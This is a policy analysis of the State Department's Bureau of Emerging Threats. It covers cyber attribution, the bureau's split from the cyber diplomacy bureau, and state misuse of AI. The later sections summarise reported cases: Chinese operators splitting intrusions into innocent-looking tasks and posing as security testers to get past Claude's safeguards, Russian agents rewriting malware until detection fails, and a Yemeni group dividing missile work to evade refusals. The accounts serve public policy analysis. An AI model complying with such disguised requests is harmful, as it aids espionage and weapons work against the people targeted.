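The government then has to decide whether to publicly name the state or group behind the attack, which is called attribution. Investigators and intelligence agencies establish who was responsible, and senior officials from several agencies make the decision. They might hesitate because an accusation could reveal how the United States knows or disrupt other negotiations with the same government. ET advises at this step, and can explain how allies would react and press the intelligence agencies to release enough evidence to convince those allies. In *Cyberspace Security Diplomacy*, a lecture to American diplomats in training,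 Ford (2020) said that the United States can sometimes share enough for its partners to be reasonably confident about who carried out an attack.

ET leads the State Department's work on a joint statement with allies. Its staff would draft a text and find out which governments will name the attacker and which will only condemn the attack. The regional bureaus would normally have to agree to the text, and US embassies would deliver it.

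The response to an attack on the country of Georgia shows how this can work. In October 2019 Russian military intelligence disrupted several thousand Georgian websites and interrupted the broadcasts of at least two television stations. Georgia issued a statement about the attack in February 2020. The United States quickly followed and identified the Russian unit responsible, as did seventeen other countries, and the European Union issued a declaration on behalf of its members. The joint accusation came about four months after the attack.

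ET advises on sanctions but does not impose them. The Treasury freezes assets and bars Americans from doing business with the people it lists, and the State Department's own sanctions office reports to a different under secretary. ET can suggest targets and explain how a sanction would affect relations with other countries. It can contribute more by persuading allies to impose sanctions too, because a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely to keep much money in American banks. DiNanno said the counterterrorism bureau's diplomacy had similarly helped persuade the European Union and Australia to designate Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps.

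The State Department itself decides on visas, but ET would probably only advise on visa bans by proposing names. DiNanno listed visa restrictions and rewards among the tools of the narcotics and law enforcement bureau. The arms control and nonproliferation bureau helps screen applicants who might gain access to sensitive technology, and denials under that program more than doubled in 2025, mostly for Chinese nationals. A visa ban is cheap and quick to impose, but it often has little effect because serving intelligence officers rarely plan personal trips to the United States.

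Justice Department prosecutors decide whether to seek an indictment, and ET has no role in that decision. On the day of Ford's October 2020 speech, prosecutors announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included some that caused blackouts in Ukraine. Such defendants seldom reach an American courtroom. If one traveled to a third country, US diplomats could press its government to arrest the defendant, and ET might support the law enforcement bureau in doing so.

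The government could also strike back at the hackers' networks. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy calls for stopping malicious activity "at its source", and Cyber Command would carry out the military operation. ET advises on this too, and its advice matters most when the hackers have rented servers in a friendly country, because its government may object to an American operation there.

ET probably leads in helping the affected partners, because it inherited CDP's office for training and assistance. It could, for example, advise a foreign health ministry on securing its hospitals. The law enforcement bureau would handle training for foreign police, whose cyber skills it already works to improve.

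ET also takes the lead in talks about international rules. The attacker in this example might argue that the 2015 UN rule against damaging critical infrastructure protects hospitals but not a company that supplies them. ET's negotiators could try to persuade other governments that it covers both. The rule is voluntary, so it mainly gives countries a shared basis for condemning the attack and imposing penalties.

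### Using the same tools for AI

Most of these steps would change little if the hackers had used AI to find the supplier's weaknesses or write their malware. But if they used a commercial AI service, the company that runs it may hold the best records of what they did, and investigators would need its cooperation. ET would also have a stronger position, since it leads the department's work on AI threats, but others would still be responsible for the sanctions and indictments.

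Limits on military AI are harder. Ford gave three reasons why traditional arms control fails in cyberspace, and they apply at least partly to AI:

- Hostile activity ranges from minor interference to acts of war, so a single legal threshold does not cover it.
- Preparations are hard to see from outside, which makes it difficult to check whether a government is complying.
- Civilians and criminals use the same technology as armies, so a ban either catches harmless uses or misses dangerous ones.

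A treaty that banned "military AI" would have all three problems. The same model can schedule truck repairs or help choose targets, and satellites that can photograph a missile silo cannot detect which of these the model is doing.

A single bureau could make it easier for diplomats to seek limits on how armed forces use AI. Péczeli (2024) argues in The Washington Quarterly that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but should not try to limit their development. For example, governments could promise that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, or that they will not direct AI-run cyberattacks at hospitals. The second promise would extend the 2015 UN rule to a new method of attack, and countries could respond to violations with the same accusations and sanctions.

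Governments could also set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. The United States and Russia opened one for cyber incidents in 2013, linking the State Department to the Russian defense ministry. Ford thought the approach behind it failed because it treated Russian hacking as a misunderstanding, when Russia's interference in the 2016 election was deliberate. That criticism applies less to AI accidents. If a software fault sent an autonomous drone across a border, both sides would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered the crossing.

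DiNanno's own standard may rule out much of this. He told senators that arms control agreements must be verifiable and enforceable to be effective. Inspectors could not easily confirm that a country keeps AI out of its nuclear launch decisions, because the country could change its software within minutes of an inspection. ET could still negotiate political promises and back them with penalties, as cyber diplomats do. But officials would then have to accept AI agreements that DiNanno would consider too weak for nuclear weapons.

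It is also unclear which bureau would negotiate. Self included lethal autonomous weapons among ET's subjects in March 2026, although DiNanno had left them out a day earlier. Any limit on AI in nuclear command would overlap with the work of the arms control and nonproliferation bureau, which handles nuclear talks. One chain of command has a practical advantage for AI here, because both bureaus report to DiNanno and he could settle the question himself.

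### Which steps need a separate bureau

ET leads on the steps that mainly involve persuading other governments, and American diplomats were taking all of those steps before ET existed. When the United States and its allies blamed Russia for the attack on Georgia, CSET was still waiting for approval, and the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues led the diplomacy. Ford told the trainees that the government already had "repeatable processes" for responding to attacks and bringing partners along. Even while arguing for CSET, he acknowledged that the department's bureaus had "coordinated smoothly". A joint statement evidently requires experienced diplomats with good contacts and access to intelligence, but not a separate bureau.

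Other offices control sanctions, visa bans and military operations, so these mostly need coordination. A bureau can help with this if its head has enough rank to be heard in meetings with the Treasury and the Pentagon. An ambassador's rank had helped CDP get heard inside the department. But this is an argument for a senior official with a clear mandate, which CDP already had.

Advance preparation is a better reason for a separate bureau. Krell warned that conflict driven by technology moves faster than diplomats do, and the four months it took to respond in the Georgian case support this. ET cannot negotiate a joint statement in minutes, but it could agree with allies beforehand on how much evidence they need, which penalties each would impose and who would call whom. This work has no deadline until an attack happens, so staff who also handle trade disputes are likely to put it off. The same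 reasoning applies to the Office of Threat Assessment, if its job is to look further ahead than the rest of the department.

A separate bureau also makes more sense for attacks that cross several fields. CDP did not handle space security, so responding to a mix of cut cables, jammed satellites and hacking would have required coordination across the department. ET can plan for all three under one head. Yet Self apparently thinks more coordination is still needed. He introduced the SHADOW Act, which would create a State Department coordinator for "hybrid warfare accountability" to improve attribution, information sharing and joint responses with allies. Supporters expect ET to do much of that work.

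The reorganization created another reason to separate the security staff. If they had stayed in CDP, they would now report to the under secretary for economic growth, the kind of arrangement Painter objected to in 2018. Moving them to ET avoided this, but Rubio could also have avoided it by leaving CDP under the deputy secretary.

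## The case against the new arrangement

Most critics of ET accept its supporters' account of the threat, and several want harsher penalties for hackers. They object to how the department organized the work and to policies they think undermine it. Former officials and policy researchers argue that security and digital economy work depend on each other, so separating them will lead to duplicated work and turf fights. Some people in the security industry doubt that diplomacy can keep up with attacks that take only minutes. Other critics point out that the United States wants allies to respond jointly to attacks while leaving international groups that help them cooperate.

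### Splitting CDP's work

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Europe subcommittee heard the argument against the split on 29 April 2025, when it reviewed CDP. William Keating, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said the plan would create the duplication the administration wanted to avoid. The hearing transcript, *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (2025), shows that all three witnesses urged Congress to keep the work together. Nobody from the administration testified. Keith Self, the Republican who chaired the hearing and later called ET essential, said this was because the Senate had confirmed few administration officials.

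Annie Fixler, the FDD cyber center director who called for stronger punishment of hostile cyber activity, also opposed the split. She told the subcommittee that it appeared to put the department's cybersecurity work at risk, and that CDP had succeeded because it integrated security with the digital economy. Livesay (2025), in *FDD sees potential cyber coordination issues under State Dept. reorganization plan*, reported that she repeated the criticism in May. A week after ET's launch, a former cyber diplomat warned in Inside Cybersecurity's *Ex-cyber diplomat* (2026) that the bureau might conflict with the department's existing structure.

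Adam Segal, who directs the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), wrote in April 2025 that separating cyber threats from the building of digital networks "does not make sense" because the two reinforce each other. He also told Cybersecurity Dive that the plan would cause "fragmentation and turf battles", problems that the department had created CDP partly to end.

The choice of a telecom supplier shows what these critics mean. Suppose a country that hosts American troops wants to build a 5G network, and a Chinese state-backed company offers the lowest price. The finance ministry would compare prices, loans and delivery dates. The defense ministry would ask whether Beijing could listen to calls on the network or shut it down in a crisis, as would the Pentagon. But the government will sign only one contract, so anyone who advises it has to weigh the cost and the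 security risk together.

American diplomats can influence the decision by warning the government about spying, helping arrange a loan for a rival supplier, or offering protection against hackers in the hope of a better hearing on telecoms. They can also help rewrite the country's procurement rules so that officials judge bids on security and reliability as well as price. In her written testimony, *Shaping the Future of Cyber Diplomacy* (FDD, 2025), Fixler called this a relatively cheap way to help American companies, since subsidized Chinese companies can always bid lower. Under the new arrangement, the warning would probably come from ET and the help with procurement from CDP. If ET warns the government before CDP can offer an affordable alternative, the government may well ignore the warning.

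Theodore Nemeroff, a former National Security Council official who co-founded Verific AI, told the subcommittee that an adversary can get into a critical system by hacking it or by selling the equipment it runs on. He wanted diplomats to treat both as one problem and gave the example of Costa Rica, where American help after a ransomware attack in 2022 led to closer cooperation on telecoms. Latesha Love-Grayer of GAO added that Costa Rica changed many of its cyber policies after working with CDP, and that these changes made Intel confident enough to invest $1.2 billion there. Two bureaus that cooperated well might have achieved the same, but they would have had to agree that Costa Rica was a priority.

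Undersea cables are a similar case. Fixler explained that American technology companies prefer to connect large population centers, where the customers are. CDP added small amounts of aid, found allied governments willing to contribute, and got cables built where the US military needed them. One such project in the Pacific Islands kept out Chinese companies that were trying to dominate the region's telecoms. CDP used a commercial deal to reach a military goal, so it is unclear which of the two present bureaus should run the next project.

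The split also affects people outside the department. In August 2025, Aspen Digital's *The Future of U.S. Cyber Diplomacy*, based on a discussion among current and former leaders from government, companies and civil society, noted that businesses and foreign governments had both benefited from having a single office to approach. In October, the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* from CSC 2.0, which continues the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, concluded that the restructuring had "fractured cyber expertise" across the department and made CDP less effective. This conclusion is not fully independent of Fixler's, because one of her FDD colleagues co-wrote CSC 2.0's report the year before.

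### Signs of overlap between ET and CDP

The two bureaus' public descriptions of their work already overlap. In March 2026 DiNanno gave undersea cables as an example of ET's work on infrastructure. Three weeks later, at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing on Adam Cassady, the nominee to lead CDP, chairman James Risch told Cassady that he would play a major role in "security of undersea infrastructure" (*Nominations*, 2026).

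Quantum technology is also on ET's list of subjects, but Cassady told senators that the reorganization had given CDP the lead on critical and emerging technologies. He promised to keep leading on quantum and to help countries find trusted alternatives to the Chinese telecom company Huawei. Two months earlier, The Record had described ET as negotiating rules on AI, quantum computing and telecommunications, which sounds much like CDP's job.

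Responsibility for aid is also unclear. ET was to take over CDP's office for international engagement and capacity building. But one of the two teams left in CDP uses foreign aid to improve allies' cybersecurity, according to *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives*, a CyberScoop opinion article from the summer of 2025. The article also reports that CDP's strategy team moved to the personal staff of the under secretary for economic growth, and its internet freedom team to the under secretary for public diplomacy. A foreign government that once dealt with CDP on all these issues could now need contacts under three under secretaries.

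None of this proves that ET and CDP are fighting. They could divide a subject sensibly, for instance by having CDP handle investment in new cables while ET responds to sabotage of existing ones. But the department has not published such a division, and without one, each new case can start an argument over who leads.

### Replies to the critics of the split

The closest the administration came to a direct reply was a written answer from Cassady to Risch, which said that bringing science and technology policy into CDP had "increased collaboration, strengthened focus, and reduced overlap". But the question was about CDP's new duties, not the loss of its security staff. Cassady's claim also helps the critics, because it implies that related work goes better in one bureau. The claim is weak evidence, since he gave no examples and was an official at another agency at the time.

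Supporters of ET can make a better argument from the negotiations on the UN cybercrime treaty, which Fixler and Self both raised. The narcotics and law enforcement bureau led the talks, and the United States backed the treaty in 2024 against CDP's advice. Fixler blamed the lead negotiator's lack of cyber expertise and wanted CDP to lead such talks in future. Self thought the episode raised doubts about CDP's real authority. CDP had security, economic and rights staff together in one bureau, but it still lacked the power to win the dispute. ET and the law enforcement bureau now report to the same under secretary, who could settle a similar disagreement.

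Fixler's recommendation is harder for ET's supporters to answer. She wanted to move all of CDP to the under secretary for arms control because she saw its mission as security, not economic development. This would have placed cyber security beside the other security bureaus, as supporters want, without dividing CDP. But staff who work on technical standards and investment would have reported to an official whose main concerns are weapons and war. Nemeroff told the subcommittee that neither the economic nor the security side was a perfect place for the bureau, and that whoever oversaw it had to care about the whole mission. When Self asked about placement, Fixler said it might matter less than keeping the bureau's parts together.

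### Whether diplomacy is too slow

David Small of Xcape and Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs had a more practical worry when ET launched, which was that diplomats might lack the technical knowledge for the job. Small joked to Computer Weekly about asking a diplomat to "debug a kernel panic" (find out why an operating system has crashed), saying the negotiations would go beautifully but the system would still crash. He also expected a period of "regulatory noise" for companies, as diplomats defined international norms that might not match how the technology works. He advised companies to contact ET's Office of Disruptive Technology early and tell it which proposed rules for AI and space systems were feasible.

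Krell said in Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026) that conflict in these fields "does not follow the timelines diplomacy was built for". He praised the bureau's place under the arms control under secretary and called its mandate sound and long overdue. He doubted only that ET would have the resources and speed to carry it out.

Both men are right about the attack itself. Malware can spread through a company before a diplomat has read the first message about it, and ET cannot stop it. But most of the bureau's work comes before and after an attack, when there is more time. At the April 2025 hearing, Self said that Chinese hackers had spent years hidden in American water, transport and energy systems, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis. Diplomats have time to respond to preparations like these if someone discovers them.

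Some diplomatic help can also arrive fairly fast. CDP's FALCON program sent private cybersecurity experts to a partner country in as little as two days. CDP first used it in late 2024, after a ransomware attack on Costa Rica's largest oil refinery. In ten days, for less than $500,000, the experts helped the refinery investigate, recover and protect itself against further attacks. That speed depended on earlier American spending on Costa Rica's cyber defenses. By contrast, after Iranian hackers destroyed government systems in Albania in 2022, the United States spent $50 million to strengthen that country's defenses.

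The reorganization may have made this kind of help harder to arrange. According to CyberScoop, the staff who respond to attacks are in ET and an aid team is in CDP. If that is still the case, officials under two different under secretaries may have to agree before the experts can travel. A well-rehearsed procedure would solve this, but it would be hard to create one in two days.

Slow measures can matter too, if the victim can hold out. In the summer of 2024, FDD experts ran an exercise in Taiwan that simulated a Chinese campaign of economic pressure and cyberattacks. American diplomatic and economic pressure did not change the plans of the team playing China, but the prospect that Taiwan could withstand the campaign gave the team pause. Afterward its members said they had most feared that the United States would persuade Asian and European allies to join the economic pressure. Fixler concluded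 that stronger defenses give diplomacy more time to work. The players were guessing at how Beijing would think, so the exercise is only suggestive, but it explains why a bureau that specializes in penalties also needs to help partners protect themselves.

A deeper worry than speed is that even prompt penalties may not work on the most capable attackers. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 CFR report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, found that American efforts to deter China's cyberattacks had not changed its behavior. American military and intelligence hackers had disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but had done little lasting damage to China's capacity. AI has made the problem more urgent because it can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

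Ferren and colleagues still want the government to prepare sanctions, export controls and coordinated measures by allies, alongside more offensive operations and much stronger defenses at home. Organizing the allied measures is the kind of work ET exists to do. Segal, who co-wrote the report, therefore supports much of the bureau's mission but opposes the way the department created it.

### Leaving three international groups

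On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations. Three of them work on cyber issues. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* describes each one and what the United States did in it:

| Group | What it does | The US role |
|---|---|---|
| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Coordinates training and other cyber help among more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 countries | Helped found it, sat on its steering committee and funded regional projects |
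| Freedom Online Coalition | Brings together 42 governments to oppose internet shutdowns, censorship and excessive surveillance | Founding member, and chair in 2023 |
| European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats | Gives EU and NATO members training and expertise on threats such as disinformation and combined cyber and physical attacks | One of the first members |

The former US official who wrote the article helped launch the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and later served as its president. That is a reason for some caution about the article's strongest claims, such as that the withdrawals will have a "crippling effect" on the three groups. But its explanation of why the forum helps the United States is persuasive. Hackers often route attacks on American targets through countries with weak defenses to avoid detection and complicate the response. Competent security teams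 in those countries can help American investigators. The United States also paid for the forum's coordination work in the Western Balkans partly to counter Russia, and in the Pacific and Southeast Asia to limit Chinese interference.

The European center, Hybrid CoE, trains governments to deal with the mixed attacks that most worry ET's supporters. Its director, Teija Tiilikainen, called the American decision "regrettable" in a statement and said the United States had been fully engaged in the center's work since it opened in 2017.

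Vu appealed to allies in Munich only a month after Trump's order. Her argument that the withdrawals removed redundancies has some merit. The United States remains active in many other international cyber bodies, as Just Security acknowledges, and it can still work through NATO or directly with other governments. It can also join its allies in accusing an attacker without going through any of the three groups, as the Georgian case showed. Of the three, the Freedom Online Coalition matters least to ET because it works mainly on censorship and human rights.

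But the administration has not shown that these particular groups are redundant. Trump's memorandum gave no separate reason for leaving each one, and described the 66 organizations collectively as redundant, wasteful, badly run or contrary to American interests, among other faults. Redundancy is an odd complaint about the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, because one of its functions is to stop donors from paying for the same training twice. Outside the forum, the United States may find it harder to learn what other donors are already doing.

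The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took a middle position in *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026). It accepted that reviewing memberships is a legitimate use of leadership, but called for something to replace what the United States had left. This seems right, as Vu's answer would be much stronger if the department could say which other body now does each group's work.

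*Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground* (Devanny and Laudrain, 2026) offers some support to both sides. It studies Brazil, India and South Africa, which belong to neither the Western nor the authoritarian camp in cyber diplomacy. Devanny and Laudrain found that economic development is central to these countries' approach, so help with cyber defenses is one of the best ways to win their cooperation. Cutting that help would probably hurt the United States and its partners and could strengthen their authoritarian rivals. However, they advise Western governments to put bilateral, regional and other small groups ahead of the UN process. An administration that wants fewer large forums could cite this advice, but only if it keeps paying for the help.

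### What each objection predicts

If the critics of the split are right, ET and CDP will probably give foreign governments conflicting advice on telecom suppliers, fund similar training in the same countries, or both claim the lead in talks on AI and quantum technology. Their disputes would also regularly reach the deputy secretary, because the two bureaus report to different under secretaries. According to Aspen Digital, avoiding these problems requires a clear division of roles, reporting lines that get leaders' attention, and a strong way to settle disagreements. If the department meets these conditions, and companies and embassies can still get one answer from it, the critics' objection will look exaggerated.

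CDP had no confirmed leader from the start of Trump's second term until 7 August 2026, when the Senate approved Cassady by 51 votes to 47, so a fair test of the new arrangement could begin only then. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, found it unclear how much influence he would have after the bureau was split and its staff cut. Confusion before his confirmation may have come from the vacancy as much as from the split.

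If the objection about speed is right, joint accusations and penalties will keep arriving months after an attack. A response within a few weeks would improve on the Georgian case. For technical help, the standard is CDP's two days. The CFR report suggests a harder test, which is whether Chinese hackers stop seeking access to American infrastructure once the penalties increase. That will be difficult to measure, since nobody can count the intrusions investigators have missed.

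If leaving the three groups does serious harm, fewer governments should join American accusations than the seventeen that did so over Georgia, and more countries should turn to China or Russia for cyber help. Fewer governments joining would not prove harm, because allies may refuse for other reasons, such as weak evidence or unrelated quarrels with Washington. The number of countries that receive American training is a more direct measure, and it should fall unless other channels can do the same work. Trump's review of the country's other memberships was still under way in January 2026, so the United States may leave more groups.

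## How Iran, China, Russia and North Korea use AI against the United States

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports ET's premise that hostile governments are turning AI into a weapon. The evidence is strongest for China and Russia, whose hackers have used AI systems to do much of the work of breaking into networks. Iranian groups have used AI for propaganda, surveillance and military research, but nobody has shown that AI played a part in the attack on Stryker, the best-known incident around the time of the bureau's launch. North Korea's best-documented use of AI is job fraud. Many of the known victims were outside the United States.

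Much of the detail comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. It assesses the "uplift" from AI, meaning how much more harm people did with AI than they could have done without it. ET's premise is more persuasive where AI gave people a skill they lacked than where it enlarged an existing problem, for example by helping a hacker work twice as fast.

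### Iran and the Stryker breach

ABC News reported that the American security firm CrowdStrike noticed an uptick in activity by pro-Iranian actors after the war with Iran began in late February 2026. The network gave no figures and did not link the uptick to AI.

On 11 March, some employees of Stryker, a Michigan medical technology company, tried to log in and saw the logo of Handala, a pro-Iranian hacking group. The attack wiped data, and Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Handala has links to Iran's intelligence agencies and claimed to have hit the company's offices in 79 countries. The group said the attack was retaliation for a US missile strike that allegedly hit an Iranian school.

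Handala's claim was the main public evidence of who carried out the attack. Insurance Journal's *Stryker Attack Mirrors Tactics Used in Iran‑Aligned Hacks* (2026) noted four days later that neither Stryker nor any security firm had confirmed the claim. It is fairly credible because whoever put the logo on Stryker's login screens must have had access to its systems, though hacking groups sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out. It is less clear whether the Iranian government, which has generally denied directing hackers, ordered the attack.

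None of these accounts mentions AI. LevelBlue's *Epic Fury Update* reported that Stryker said it had found no sign of ransomware or malware. Stryker also said the attack had affected its Microsoft systems. The hackers may therefore have used stolen passwords and the company's own administrative tools, which would not have required AI. AI could have helped them find a way in, but there is no public evidence that it did. The breach supports the case for ET's work on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure much more than the case for its work on AI.

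Anthropic's cases are better evidence of Iranian AI use. In one, a user linked to Iran used Claude to build software that tracked US naval forces in the region and produced "targeting handbooks". The handbooks drew only on public material, including ship and aircraft transponder codes, ways to search commercial satellite images, and names of American personnel taken from photo captions. The user also had Claude list known flaws in ships' communications equipment. Claude's main contribution was combining scattered facts into recommendations, which would normally take a team of analysts. Anthropic did not report that anyone had used the handbooks in an attack.

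Another Iranian-linked user profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, looked for information on Americans, and used Claude to make malware harder to recognize. In a third case, three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals and to adapt government bulletins into several languages, work that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. During the war, the network attributed false claims to American research institutions, including CSIS and RAND. Anthropic found the content on several platforms, notably in channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guard on an Iranian messaging service, but did not show that it had persuaded many Americans.

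The Iranian state also used Claude against its own people. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it linked with high confidence to Iran's domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but often helped with their surveillance software.

### China's AI-run hacking

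The Chinese operation that Pat Fallon cited in defense of ET remains the best-documented case of AI running most of a state intrusion. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers whom the company detected in mid-September 2025 and considers state-sponsored. They targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

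A human operator chose each target. Software the group had built around Claude then split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in, then waited for a human to approve the break-in. Once inside, it worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

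AI mostly let the hackers work faster and at greater volume, and they relied mainly on standard, freely available tools. But the group also gave AI most of the job of deciding which stolen files mattered, which is an analyst's work. Claude's reports often exaggerated its findings and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic did not publicly name the victims or explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state, which routinely denies hacking other countries.

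Researchers outside Anthropic found similar methods in June 2026, when the security firm Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong holding the hackers' logs and code stolen from victims. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the hackers had used Claude and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to rework attack code and write fake web pages. They breached government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms on three continents. Hunt.io saw only early reconnaissance of American targets.

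A month later hackers used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government. Over four days the agents mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to the Israeli firm Dream, which discovered the attack. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that experts believed it was the first fully autonomous attack on government agencies. But Taiwan's digital ministry called it a mix of AI agents and conventional hacking, and said the agencies had dealt with it successfully, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). Experts suspected China, but neither Dream nor the ministry confirmed where the attack came from.

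On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI-powered tool called Artex to breach several US agencies. The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) also lists the Department of Agriculture. The report is only a day old, and officials still describe China's role as a suspicion.

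A Chinese user who knew no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters there. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and checked whether the deception was convincing. Anthropic thought, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Another user, whom the company linked to Chinese military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defenses, with Claude helping to design it and write the code. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and Patriot missile batteries. There is no evidence that China's armed forces have adopted the software.

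It can be hard to tell whether a Chinese hacking group works for the state. Anthropic traced one espionage operation to a group in Changsha that included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The group targeted about fifty organizations around the world and had AI agents search continuously for unknown flaws in security products. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Other agents collected public material from US military and government websites. However, the group focused its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which is unusual for a foreign intelligence operation.

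### The dispute over copying American models

The United States also accuses Chinese companies of copying American AI through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is about secretly collecting a competitor's answers on a huge scale, usually through fake accounts.

Anthropic accused three Chinese labs in February 2026 and a total of seven in September. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. This let Anthropic see sensitive Chinese and Russian material, including login details for a Russian government database.

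The US government made similar accusations in an advisory that month. It said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026). Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* lists six companies that the advisory named, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese companies. Its foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, The Next Web reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry had already responded to claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and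 Emerging Technology, which translated that response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied the copying while arguing that distillation is common in both countries.

The ministry's charge of double standards has some merit. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusations alongside the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has asked for stronger export controls. Existing controls may not cover the practice. Kevin Wolf, a former senior export control official, told Fortune (2026) in June that sending questions to a model over the internet does not count as exporting it.

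Much of the harm from copying a model is commercial, and the copying is not itself an attack. It matters to ET mainly because the copies lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

### Russia

The best-documented Russian case is an espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and against people connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic considers the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers stole email from at least eight organizations and drone technology from manufacturers.

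The group used AI at every stage, most importantly to keep its malware hidden. Security companies normally study malware and update their products to recognize it, which forces hackers to spend time and money on a new version. Here, AI agents tested the malware against security products and rewrote any version that was detected, repeating this until the products missed it. Besides speeding up the work, this weakens a defense that relied on making new versions slow and expensive to produce. Anthropic said that such hackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

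Some outside evidence supports the case. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. Google's threat researchers had reported a different operation in November 2025, in which Russian military intelligence hackers deployed malware in Ukraine that used a freely available Chinese AI model to generate commands to run on victims' computers. Moscow generally denies such accusations.

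Russian state media also used Claude, mostly for audiences outside the United States. Staff and contractors used it to turn Russian material into articles for readers in Moldova, Latin America and Africa, and into scripts and captions for the English-language broadcaster RT. AI let one person do the work of several editors. The audience came mainly from the outlets' existing channels, and one post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

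A procurement case may matter more to diplomats. A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods with military uses, including German-made magnetic sensors. In reports to a superior, the manager openly said the aim was to get around European trade controls. This kind of misuse is hard for an AI company to spot because each request looked like ordinary office work.

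### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea places technology workers in foreign companies under false names and takes much of their pay, in violation of sanctions. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described workers who had used Claude to invent professional histories, pass coding tests and do their jobs at large American technology companies. Some apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. AI removed a limit on the scheme, because the regime had previously needed years to train such workers.

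North Korean workers were already posing as Americans before capable chatbots were widely available. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona resident, to eight and a half years in prison for helping them in a scheme that ran mostly before then, from 2020 to 2023. Prosecutors said the scheme had reached more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million.

The fraud is one of the better-proven cases in this section because court records document it, but the evidence that AI was used still comes from a company. Anthropic's September 2026 report doesn't describe any North Korean cases. The workers may have switched to other models or hidden themselves better, or Anthropic may have chosen different examples. North Korea has long denied running cybercrime operations.

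### Terrorist groups

In the clearest recent case that might involve a terrorist group, Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and two missile programs, one with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometers. The group used Claude in place of human software engineers, assigning different copies to write code, do research and check the results.

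The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group got around some of them by hiding its purpose and splitting up the work. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had also built simulation software that runs without Claude.

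Anthropic did not say who the users worked for. The Houthis are the obvious suspects because they control most of northern Yemen and already have missiles. The United States lists them as a foreign terrorist organization. Anthropic found that users like these already had relevant expertise and hardware, so the case is not evidence that terrorists with no engineering background can now build guided weapons.

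### What downloadable models change

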